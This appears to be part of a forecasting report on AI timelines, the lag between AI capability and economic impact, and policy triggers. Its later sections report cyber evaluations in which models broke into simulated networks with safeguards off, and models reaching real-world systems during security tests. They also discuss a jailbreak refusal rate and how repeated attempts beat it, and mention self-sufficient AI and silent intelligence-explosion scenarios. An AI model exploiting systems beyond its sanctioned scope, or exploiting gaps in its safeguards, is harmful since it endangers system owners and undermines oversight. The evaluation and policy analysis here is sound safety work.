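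None of the simple extrapolations in the update uses revenue. The main new evidence is a measured change in the pace of progress, which reflects the capability in question more directly than sales do. But the share of that change due to AI is an estimate of AI's effect on productivity at one company, and critics have focused on that estimate.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute grows as usual, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than usual, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine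 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate of the necessary uplift to about 10x. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12x.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift is nearly that high. The 12x comes from polls that staff answered with emoji on the company's chat system. METR also ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not compute for experiments, and a lab has good reason to give more of that to researchers who become more productive. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual pace, that alone would have made overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

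Tadepalli then asks how many researchers a company would give up to keep frontier AI. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. His figure is consistent with a rule that working seven times as fast is worth 49 times as many people, since adding people brings diminishing returns. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would have given up only 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI, which implies an uplift of about 1.3x.

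This comparison is not quite fair because OpenAI's respondents were choosing between frontier AI and the older GPT-5.2, rather than between AI and no AI, so their total uplift must be higher than 1.3x. The question is still better than asking people how many times faster they work. It is close to the definition of Automated Coder, and a lab could repeat it every few months to track whether the answer is approaching 100%.

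METR's report is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI caused four-fifths of it. The forecast for 2027 depends on AI's contribution being large and continuing to grow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A speed-up defined by economic value

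The 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute included economics in its definition of AI progress. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become at least three times as fast. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

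Measuring growth in effective compute requires a way to tell when two very different models are equally good. For a powerful model built in 2028, the growth since 2026 is the factor by which a team using 2026 algorithms would have had to increase its computing power to match it, given about three months to adapt. No single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability, and the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, misses the gains from later training that produced reasoning models. The pilot therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would examine the models and judge their relative economic value.

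Such a panel has an advantage over revenue because it can disregard prices, marketing and the supply of chips. It would still have to decide whether a model's value means what customers would gain from it today or what they could gain after reorganizing their work around it. If value means today's gain, slow adoption makes the model look less capable. The panel is also hypothetical, so there is no obvious way to resolve the question.

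| Condition | Experts' median chance of a threefold speed-up | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters. The experts' median barely changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to do well on such projects, though with eight people the median may not show large changes in individual forecasts. Neither group would learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many forecasters already expected AI to master it by 2027. The expert forecasters thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

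The participants also forecast four extreme events, covering a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, so the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

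A month-long research test could therefore settle much of the disagreement about faster AI research but very little of the disagreement about its consequences. Karger's economists also disagreed mostly about effects, but 18 people are too few to confirm that pattern. The pattern was visible in the pilot only because energy use and disasters were separate questions. If the pilot had asked about economic consequences instead, they would have overlapped with the panel's measure of progress, and faster progress would have partly meant a faster rise in economic value by definition.

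### When sales stand in for capability

Using economic data to estimate when a capability arrives makes sense when direct tests are poor. Companies report revenue often, and customers who pay for a coding agent month after month have tried it on real work. Uplift also depends on reliability and on how well AI fits into a team, which short tests don't measure.

The drawback is that the revenue rule hides the lag between capability and revenue. It assumes that a given rise in ECI brings a given rise in sales, but that relationship has been unstable in 2026. Between the start of the year and August, the index rose from 154 to 161, the figure the model used for that month. The rule implies a 2.9-fold increase in revenue over that period, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold. By November the index had reached 174, which implies a further increase of more than sevenfold,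 but combined revenue had grown by only about a quarter since August.

Three months is a short time, and the model's 161 may not be strictly comparable with a published record of 174. Still, the shortfall could mean that customers need time to put better models to use, that the labs lack the chips to serve them, or that an extra ECI point now adds less practical value. A forecaster who tracked the two series separately could treat the first possibility as a lag and measure it as sales caught up.

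In the merged model, weak sales instead delay the forecast date of the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that Automated Coder corresponds to $1 trillion in annualized revenue for the leading company. Under the original rule, getting there from Anthropic's $81 billion takes 16 more ECI points, or 13 months at the 15 points a year that the model assumed in August. If sales stalled and the refitted rule became fourfold growth per 15 points, it would take 27 points, or 22 months. Automated Coder would seem nine months further away even though no model had got worse. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn suggests that such a slump is plausible.

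The project's website lets visitors run the model on one anchor at a time. If future updates move the revenue-based date later while the uplift-based date stays about the same, the most likely explanation is that something is holding back sales, which would not be visible in the mixed forecast.

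## How forecasters state the lag between capability and impact

The AI Futures Project's revenue rule includes a delay between better models and higher sales, so readers can't learn its length from the forecast. Other forecasters discuss the lag between capability and impact, but they often don't give a number of years, or they give two dates that readers are tempted to subtract.

### Five formats

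| Format | Example | What a reader can recover | What a reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rationale | A professional forecaster's comment that job losses will trail capability | The reasons for the delay | Its length, or how sure the forecaster is |
| Two separate dates | Metaculus medians for general AI and for a 30% leap in world output | Which median comes first | The typical lag, or whether an early capability would bring an early impact |
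| Two series on one chart | Job forecasts beside scores for exposure to AI | Whether the two move together | The lag, unless the chart marks a start point and an end point |
| Conditional forecast for a later year | Economists' growth forecasts for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | The size of the effect by that year | When the effect began |
| Direct question | Metaculus' question on the years between AGI and a 25% leap in output | The lag and its range | The date of either event |

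Verbal rationales are the hardest to score. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the AI revolution could take a century. Both expect a gradual change, but "suddenly" could mean within two months or within ten years, so someone who expects half of all office jobs to disappear within eight years of AGI could agree with Narayanan's sentence. Lambert doesn't name an event that would mark the end of the revolution.

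Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub has a chart comparing its job forecasts with researchers' scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but the chart can't be used to measure a lag because the exposure scores have no dates. At the launch in April 2026, forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. The comparison is useful for finding exceptions, such as teachers, whose jobs depend on classroom norms that the scores leave out.

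Forecasters can state the lag better with two dated series, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and revenue. When both are plotted over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between a chosen point on each line. Readers tend to compare the lines' heights instead, which depend on how the designer scaled the axes.

A conditional forecast for a single date doesn't show when the impact begins. If economists expect growth of 3.5% around 2050 after rapid AI progress by 2030, they might expect growth to speed up in 2032 or in 2048. Asking them to also forecast growth for 2032, 2035 and 2040 under the same condition would show roughly when they expect the change.

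### Why subtracting medians misleads

The usual way to get a lag from two dates is to subtract the median date of the capability from the median date of the impact. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Capability | Impact | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2050 | 22 years |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2041 | 2 years |

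The median capability and impact dates are nine years apart, but the median lag is two years. Subtracting one median date from the other mixes two futures, because the median capability date comes from future B and the median impact date comes from future C.

Publishing every date wouldn't solve the problem, because a reader who saw the two lists separately couldn't tell which dates the forecaster had paired. There are six ways to pair the three capability dates with the three impact dates, and the median lag ranges from 2 to 13 years depending on the pairing. It is 13 years if 2028 goes with 2041, 2032 with 2050, and 2040 with 2034.

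The average lag equals the difference between the average dates, which is eight years and four months across the six cases. But one very long lag can dominate an average, as the 22-year lag does here, and an average doesn't exist if the impact might never happen.

In the table, the earliest capability comes with the longest lag. Subtracting medians can also give the wrong lag when the lag is unrelated to how long the capability takes to arrive. Suppose the capability takes 1, 2 or 10 years to arrive, the lag is also 1, 2 or 10 years, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The median wait is 2 years for the capability but 11 for the impact, because five of the nine combinations include at least one 10-year delay. Subtraction therefore gives a lag of 9 years, although the median lag is 2.

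Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a real example. Its author forecasts when an AI company would do better to fire all its researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and when AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The medians for these two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, yet the author's median estimate of the time between them is about 1.75 years. The post's explanation is that each stage has some chance of taking very long and those chances add up, as in the nine combinations.

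The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1.75-year figure is conditional on the earlier milestone arriving before 2035, and the author thinks an early arrival goes with faster progress afterward. Some of the difference therefore comes from leaving out scenarios with slower progress. Still, the gap between medians is a poor guide to the lag even for one careful forecaster, and a worse one on Metaculus, where different people supplied the two dates.

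A forecaster can avoid the error by writing down, say, twenty plausible futures with both dates in each, calculating the lag in each, and reporting the median lag. The same method works with simulation runs.

### When the impact never comes, or comes first

Some effects may never follow from a capability, and a forecast that gives only a number of years leaves out that possibility. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, contains a forecast that includes it. They discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand their own power plants, mines and chip factories if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, a chance of less than 10% within 20 years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

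Lee's answer is ambiguous. The event has a 50% chance of happening within 50 years if his median covers all futures, including those where it never happens, but a 40% to 45% chance if the median covers only futures where it does happen. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's headline date for AGI had the same ambiguity.

The simplest rule is to count "never" as the longest possible lag. The median lag is then a number of years as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%. Above 50%, the median is "never", and the forecaster should instead give the chance of the impact within 5, 10 and 20 years of the capability.

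Nobody can observe that an impact will never happen, so a question needs a cutoff, such as 20 years after the capability appears. Analysts must also include cases where the impact has not yet happened. If they look in 2026 at capabilities that AI first showed in 2023, every lag that has ended is three years or less. Averaging only those lags would make diffusion seem fast even if it is slow.

If the capability never arrives, there is no lag to measure. Forecasters should therefore estimate the lag on the assumption that the capability arrives by a stated date, and separately give the probability that it does.

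The impact can also come before the capability criterion is met. Customers may pay for AI that helps with part of a job years before AI can do the whole job, or the economy may change for reasons unrelated to AI. Deployment might even have to come first. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will become available only once AI is deployed throughout the economy.

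Forecasters should record a negative lag when the impact comes before the capability. The Metaculus question allows for this by asking how many years "before (or after)" AGI the leap in output will come. Dropping negative lags makes the typical lag look too long. In the matching that pairs a capability date of 2040 with an impact date of 2034, leaving out the lag of minus six years raises the median from 13 years to 15.5. But if a forecaster gives a high probability to a negative lag, the capability threshold is probably too demanding, and a lower one would be more informative.

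### How long earlier technologies took

Forecasters who expect a long lag usually cite electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on the history site HNN that draws on economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

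The layout of steam-powered factories delayed the gains from electric motors. Each factory ran on one huge engine, so its owners stacked the floors around it and drove every machine from belts turning at the same speed. Replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when companies gave machines their own motors and arranged factories around the flow of work, which often required new buildings.

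Sarma and colleagues put the lag between first adoption and productivity gains across manufacturing at two to four decades. The choice of start event alone could explain that range. The lag is nearly four decades if counted from the generating stations of 1881, and about two if counted from 1900, when few factories had switched to electricity.

Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related delay, the productivity J-curve, which comes partly from how productivity is measured. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. The company sells less that year, and measured productivity falls, because national accounts mostly don't count the redesign as output. Later the new processes raise sales with no matching increase in measured investment, so measured productivity growth is too high. A question about measured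 productivity could resolve "no" in the years when companies are investing most in AI. The weak productivity data of 2026 are consistent with this explanation, but also with AI not having helped much yet.

Studies of many technologies give average lags, which people often quote out of context. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and reports an average of 42 years.

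Both averages measure how long a technology takes to reach a typical country, including countries far from where it began, so neither is a forecast of how long AI will take to change the American economy. They also exclude how heavily people use the technology after it arrives, which *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* estimates separately. AI that people reach over the internet can arrive in a day, and nearly all of the lag will be the time people take to use it heavily.

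The same research suggests that diffusion has sped up. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. They also found that diffusion doesn't follow the usual S-shaped logistic curve when it is measured by intensity of use, so forecasters who fit one to early figures on AI use have reason to be wary of the date it gives.

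Jobs can take time to disappear even when the work is no longer needed. In Molgaard's example from the Labor Automation Hub, the number of photographic process workers in the United States took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their task was already effectively obsolete. The number fell by about 13% a year. The Hub's launch forecast for the most exposed occupations was a 17.2% fall over ten years, or less than 2% a year.

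The photographic example is weaker evidence about the lag. Digital cameras were in wide use well before 2010, so the five years measure how fast the jobs disappeared once the decline had begun and omit the delay before it. The example also covers only one occupation, which Molgaard chose because it collapsed.

### Whether AI will spread faster

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern as older technologies like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because people, organizations and institutions change slowly.

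Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also suggest that readers who moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood it. This is fair, because a weak model is evidence about capability, and their thesis is largely about the lag between capability and impact. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute their thesis.

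Narayanan allows for one exception, a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. METR's November findings about Anthropic make that exception more pressing. But faster research at one company doesn't make hospitals or builders adopt AI sooner, and Narayanan argued in July that even self-improving AI would not end people's jobs all at once.

Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers not to assume that historical lags between capability and impact will hold. They note that companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also suggest that sufficiently capable AI could shorten the lag by helping to deploy itself.

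The adoption data for 2025 and 2026 support both sides, because some measure how many people use AI and others measure how much they rely on it. Stanford HAI found that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Its estimate of the value that American consumers get from these tools rose by 54% in a year, and the median value per user tripled. Seventy percent of surveyed organizations used generative AI in at least one part of the business.

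Deeper use, such as handing work to AI agents, is rarer. About a third of organizations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and in almost every function the expected cuts were larger than those seen so far. Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", because most people's contact with it amounts to better search results and amusing pictures.

Even the measured speed of adoption depends on the start event. Stanford HAI counts from the mass-market launch, but GPT-3, an earlier model with some of the same abilities, had been available since 2020. Access to capable AI is also not enough to produce heavy use, since adoption varies widely among rich countries with access to the same products. Adoption is 61% in Singapore, more than twice the rate in the United States, which ranks 24th although it leads in building the models.

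How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends on what is delaying it. If a company lacks programmers to connect its systems or staff to redesign its procedures, AI can supply some of that labor, which electricity could not do for factory owners in 1900. AI helps less if the company is waiting for a regulator, a union agreement or a new building.

The lag is likely to be even longer for physical work. Lee points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanoid robot with human abilities to at least 100 million cheap, repairable ones.

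Cotra's view of growth is close to Lee's. She notes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and asks whether Lee would extrapolate if production of good ones doubled annually. Starting from 10,000 in the first year, total production would pass 100 million in a little over 13 years, which is within Lee's range. They disagree more about whether that period of growth has begun. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly lack good enough AI, while Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability also fall far short.

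Historical average lags are a weak basis for estimating AI's median lag, but they are a good reason to allow for the possibility of a very long lag. The lag has already proved short for the number of users. But to rule out lags of twenty years or more for productivity and employment, forecasters would need a specific reason to think that AI can remove the need for slow reorganization.

### Cotra's six milestones

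A forecaster can also divide the path from capability to impact into several dated stages. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines three levels of automation and applies each to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI.

| Level | Definition | Cotra's expectation for AI research, April 2026 |
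|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly | Within a couple of years, or possibly already reached |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people | Another couple of years later |
| Supremacy | The sector would do better without people | Within another year |

Losing the machines and losing the people are separate tests, as farming shows. Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, because tractors don't run farms on their own, so agriculture has not reached adequacy.

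The definitions matter because, as Cotra points out, people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast by changing how they define it. Her earlier milestone, full automation of AI research, required that firing a lab's technical staff slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. Parity replaces the percentage with a comparison, but nobody will run the experiment needed to test it. AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no lab would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it.

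Redwood Research gives Cotra's medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, about two and a half years apart. Its author's medians are early 2031 and late 2034, but the second milestone is broader and includes the ability to win wars. Both gaps are differences between medians, so the typical lag each forecaster expects is probably shorter.

That interval includes some of the lag between capability and uptake. A single company could reach the research milestones in its own offices, but parity in production requires AI and robots at work in mines, power stations and factories. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that once AI research no longer benefits from people, automating production would mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Someone could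 accept all her research dates and still reject this forecast of fast diffusion.

Cotra's April forecasts are probably outdated. In November, she called METR's report on Anthropic the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and wrote that, read naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

Suppose Cotra moved the median forecast for research parity two years earlier, to early 2028. If the lag stayed the same, the median for production parity would move to mid-2030. If factories and robots were the limiting factor, it would stay in mid-2032 and the lag would grow to four and a half years. Readers can't tell from the two medians which to expect, but they could from a forecast of the lag at different capability dates.

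### A model statement of a lag

To state the lag completely, a forecaster names a start event and an end event, gives a probability distribution that allows for negative lags, and includes the chance that the end event never happens. The example below is for the freelance market and uses invented probabilities.

The forecast reuses the thresholds from the invented pair of questions about the Remote Labor Index and Upwork. The start event is the day the index's leaderboard first lists an AI agent with an automation rate of at least 75%, under the same rules on evaluators and budget. The end event is the last day of the first calendar year in which clients' total spending on Upwork is at least 25% below its 2026 level. The forecast assumes that the start event happens by the end of 2030.

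| When the end event happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before the start event | 5% |
| Up to 1 year after it | 15% |
| 1 to 3 years after it | 20% |
| 3 to 6 years after it | 20% |
| 6 to 15 years after it | 15% |
| More than 15 years after it | 5% |
| Never | 20% |

The median lag is about four and a half years if "never" counts as the longest lag and three years if "never" is left out, so the forecaster should say which median they are reporting. For scoring, the last two rows become a single outcome, "not within 15 years". The forecaster should also state in a sentence the main cause of delay, such as clients' distrust of unsupervised work, and say whether the lag would be longer if the start event came as early as 2027.

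Readers can update the table as events unfold. If a qualifying agent appears in mid-2029 and spending has not yet fallen by a quarter, the first row no longer applies. The chance that spending falls that far within the next three years is then 35 out of the remaining 95, or about 37%.

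## Whether impact questions resolve in time to guide decisions

Impact questions can resolve in time to guide some decisions but not others, depending on how long a response takes to prepare and how quickly the harm occurs. A government can use a well-stated lag to estimate roughly when to expect an effect, but not to judge whether it can safely wait for one. A common objection to impact questions is that by the time GDP or employment figures settle a question about transformative AI, officials will already have made the safety decisions that mattered, or missed the chance to make them. This objection applies only to decisions that can't wait for those figures.

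### The arithmetic of a warning

Suppose a developer publicly demonstrates a capability on date C. Three other quantities determine whether a warning comes in time:

- L, the lag between the demonstration and the first harm
- S, the time official figures take to reveal the harm, including the months before it stands out from ordinary variation
- A, the time needed to act, from the decision to a working response

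Suppose the capability question resolves at time C, the harm begins L later, and the impact question resolves S after that. If a government needs time A to prepare and starts as soon as the capability question resolves, it is ready at C + A, which is L − A before the harm begins. If it waits for the impact question, it is ready at C + L + S + A, which is S + A after the harm begins.

A government that waits for the figures responds S + A months after the first harm, whether AI takes two years or twenty to affect the world. A long lag helps only a government that starts before the figures arrive. Waiting is more harmful when more of the damage happens in those first S + A months.

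How early an impact question resolves, relative to the decision it should guide, can vary widely, as two invented cases show. In the first, an AI model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and somebody uses the pathogen in a single attack. The response is to add safeguards to the model and have DNA suppliers screen their orders. In the second, AI can do most bookkeeping, and employers cut bookkeeping jobs at a steady rate over five years. The response is a retraining program.

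| | Pathogen | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Capability demonstrated (C) | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Lag to the first harm (L) | 12 months | 24 months |
| Harm begins | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Time for figures to reveal it (S) | 4 months | 18 months |
| Time needed to act (A) | 6 months | 24 months |
| Response ready, starting from the capability | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Response ready, starting from the figures | November 2029 | July 2033 |
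| Share of the harm done by that later date | All of it | 70% |

Waiting for impact figures is useless against the pathogen, because the safeguards would be six months late even if the figures appeared immediately (S = 0). If the government starts work when the capability is demonstrated, the safeguards are ready six months before the attack, but only because the lag between demonstration and attack is a year. If the lag were four months, the attack would come in May 2028 and the safeguards in July. The government would then have to rely on a forecast and prepare the safeguards before the demonstration. If switching them on after the demonstration took a month, they would be ready in February.

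A late retraining program still helps the bookkeepers who haven't yet lost their jobs, and some of those who have. If the government had set up the program in advance and needed only three months to open it, the government could wait for the figures and have the program ready in October 2031, after 35% of the losses had occurred. If it started the full program when AI reached the capability, the program would be ready on the day the layoffs began, but the government would have spent two years paying for something it might never need.

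Sometimes there is no lag between measuring a capability and seeing its impact. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in September by the security news site The Record, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Because the intrusions happened during the tests, no published result could have warned the owners of those systems.

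An impact series might also stay flat until it is too late. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. In that case, steady GDP and employment figures would be no reassurance. In a "turbocharged economy", by contrast, AI drives growth and job losses across many sectors well before an intelligence explosion, so impact questions would give plenty of warning. Forethought finds the case for planning mainly around the silent path weak, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps. But nobody can tell from flat economic data alone which path the world is on.

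### RAND's advice on triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence for different decisions. They advise governments to base safety and security policy on demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Evaluators therefore need access to models before release. Policy on jobs and education can respond to observed effects, such as displacement and wage changes. Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

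They qualify the first two rules. A dangerous capability does not automatically favor attackers, because real-world obstacles may stop them from using it. Waiting for economic effects assumes that disruption takes years, but if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because workers would have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

The most important qualification is that the government can wait for evidence before it opens a program, but it has to design the program and have the means to respond in place beforehand. Sarma and colleagues point out that room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance, places on training courses and benefits that workers can take from job to job all require years of legislative and administrative work. In the bookkeeping example, preparation cuts the share of losses that occur before the program opens from 70% to 35%, even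 if the forecast and the statistics don't improve.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of going further and writing the response into law, so that a given test score automatically triggers a given measure. AI has already passed professional exams, saturated benchmarks meant to last for years and reached consumers very quickly, and none of these events changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

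Yet the same review recommends "clear reassessment triggers", such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The two positions are compatible if crossing a threshold obliges officials to reassess a policy but leaves the outcome open. Because a reassessment is easier to ignore than an automatic measure, a useful trigger would name the official who must carry it out, the deadline and the options already prepared. Another problem is that most of the data needed for the research trigger are inside the labs.

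### What a threshold does inside a lab

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". Preliminary test results for Astra, its next major model, were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical", and it began to act on that basis. This is a sensible way to gain time, because developers can act on safety as soon as they can't show that a system is below a threshold. They don't have to wait for proof that it has passed the threshold, which a forecasting question would need. This matters most when tests take a long time or give unclear results.

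OpenAI responded by adding safeguards rather than withholding the model. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if 8.5% of requests get through, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and broader monitoring to accounts it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

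### Cyber tests and cyberattacks in 2026

Cybersecurity has both capability and impact series for 2026. The capability results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI said it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

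By December AISI had a harder test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026): a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had extra starting access because of a setup error. The result therefore doesn't show what the public versions would do to a company with an alert security team.

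Evidence on attacks comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that NCSC officials had spent much of the autumn expecting a rise in attacks that they could not yet see. Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), and Martin summarized its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

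| Date in 2026 | Capability tests | Attacks and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | |
| June | | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will transform cyber operations within months |
| September 22 | | Software makers are issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks |
| November 3 | | The NCSC's head warns of a possible "unprecedented rise"; still no corresponding rise in exploitation |
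| November 24 | | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| December 1 | Two OpenAI models solve Zero Energy | |

The attacks were not a delayed version of what AISI had tested, so the five months from April to September in the table don't measure a lag. Martin reports that attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks, originally built to test a company's own defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

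GPT-6.2 Astra can't have caused a rise that began in September either, since AISI was still testing a pre-release version in mid-November. Resold access might have given some attackers a frontier model such as Mythos Preview or one of its rivals, but the published findings don't include a count. The lag more likely began when a cheap open model, running in a free framework, could first carry out a routine attack by itself. AISI could estimate that date by running The Last Ones on open models and recording when one first finished it for less than, say, $50.

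The gap between a frontier result and wider access may be short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model became the second to complete a full attack simulation. AISI believes such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, one company's safeguards can delay misuse only until a less careful developer catches up.

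The attack series was also delayed, as the NCSC dated the rise to September but did not report it until late November. The earlier statements may still have been accurate, because they concerned a rise as large as the surge in patches, not AI-assisted attacks in particular. "A marked rise" is also too vague to settle a forecasting question, which would need a count. Even a count could mislead, because current frameworks are easy to detect but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier, so recorded attacks could fall while real ones increased.

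The two series also support different decisions. The NCSC says organizations could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen by following good security practice, such as protecting keys and interfaces that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The December test gives owners of well-secured networks a reason to prepare too. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience without waiting for attacks of that kind, which is consistent with RAND's rule for security policy.

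### What a forecast is worth before it resolves

Defenders of impact questions reasonably answer the timing objection by noting that a forecast can inform a decision long before anyone knows whether it was right. For example, a minister deciding how many training places to fund in 2027 can already use the Labor Automation Hub's forecasts for 2035 and watch how they change after a new model comes out.

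It is hard to know how far to trust forecasts on distant questions, because forecasters have little reason to be accurate. Sarma and colleagues note that markets handle these questions poorly because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens by 2050 and trades at 90 cents. A trader who is certain of the event would earn about 11% if the contract paid out in a year, but only 0.4% a year over 24 years. Almost any savings account would pay more, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. Because few people trade on such questions, somebody with a stake in AI could also move the price cheaply.

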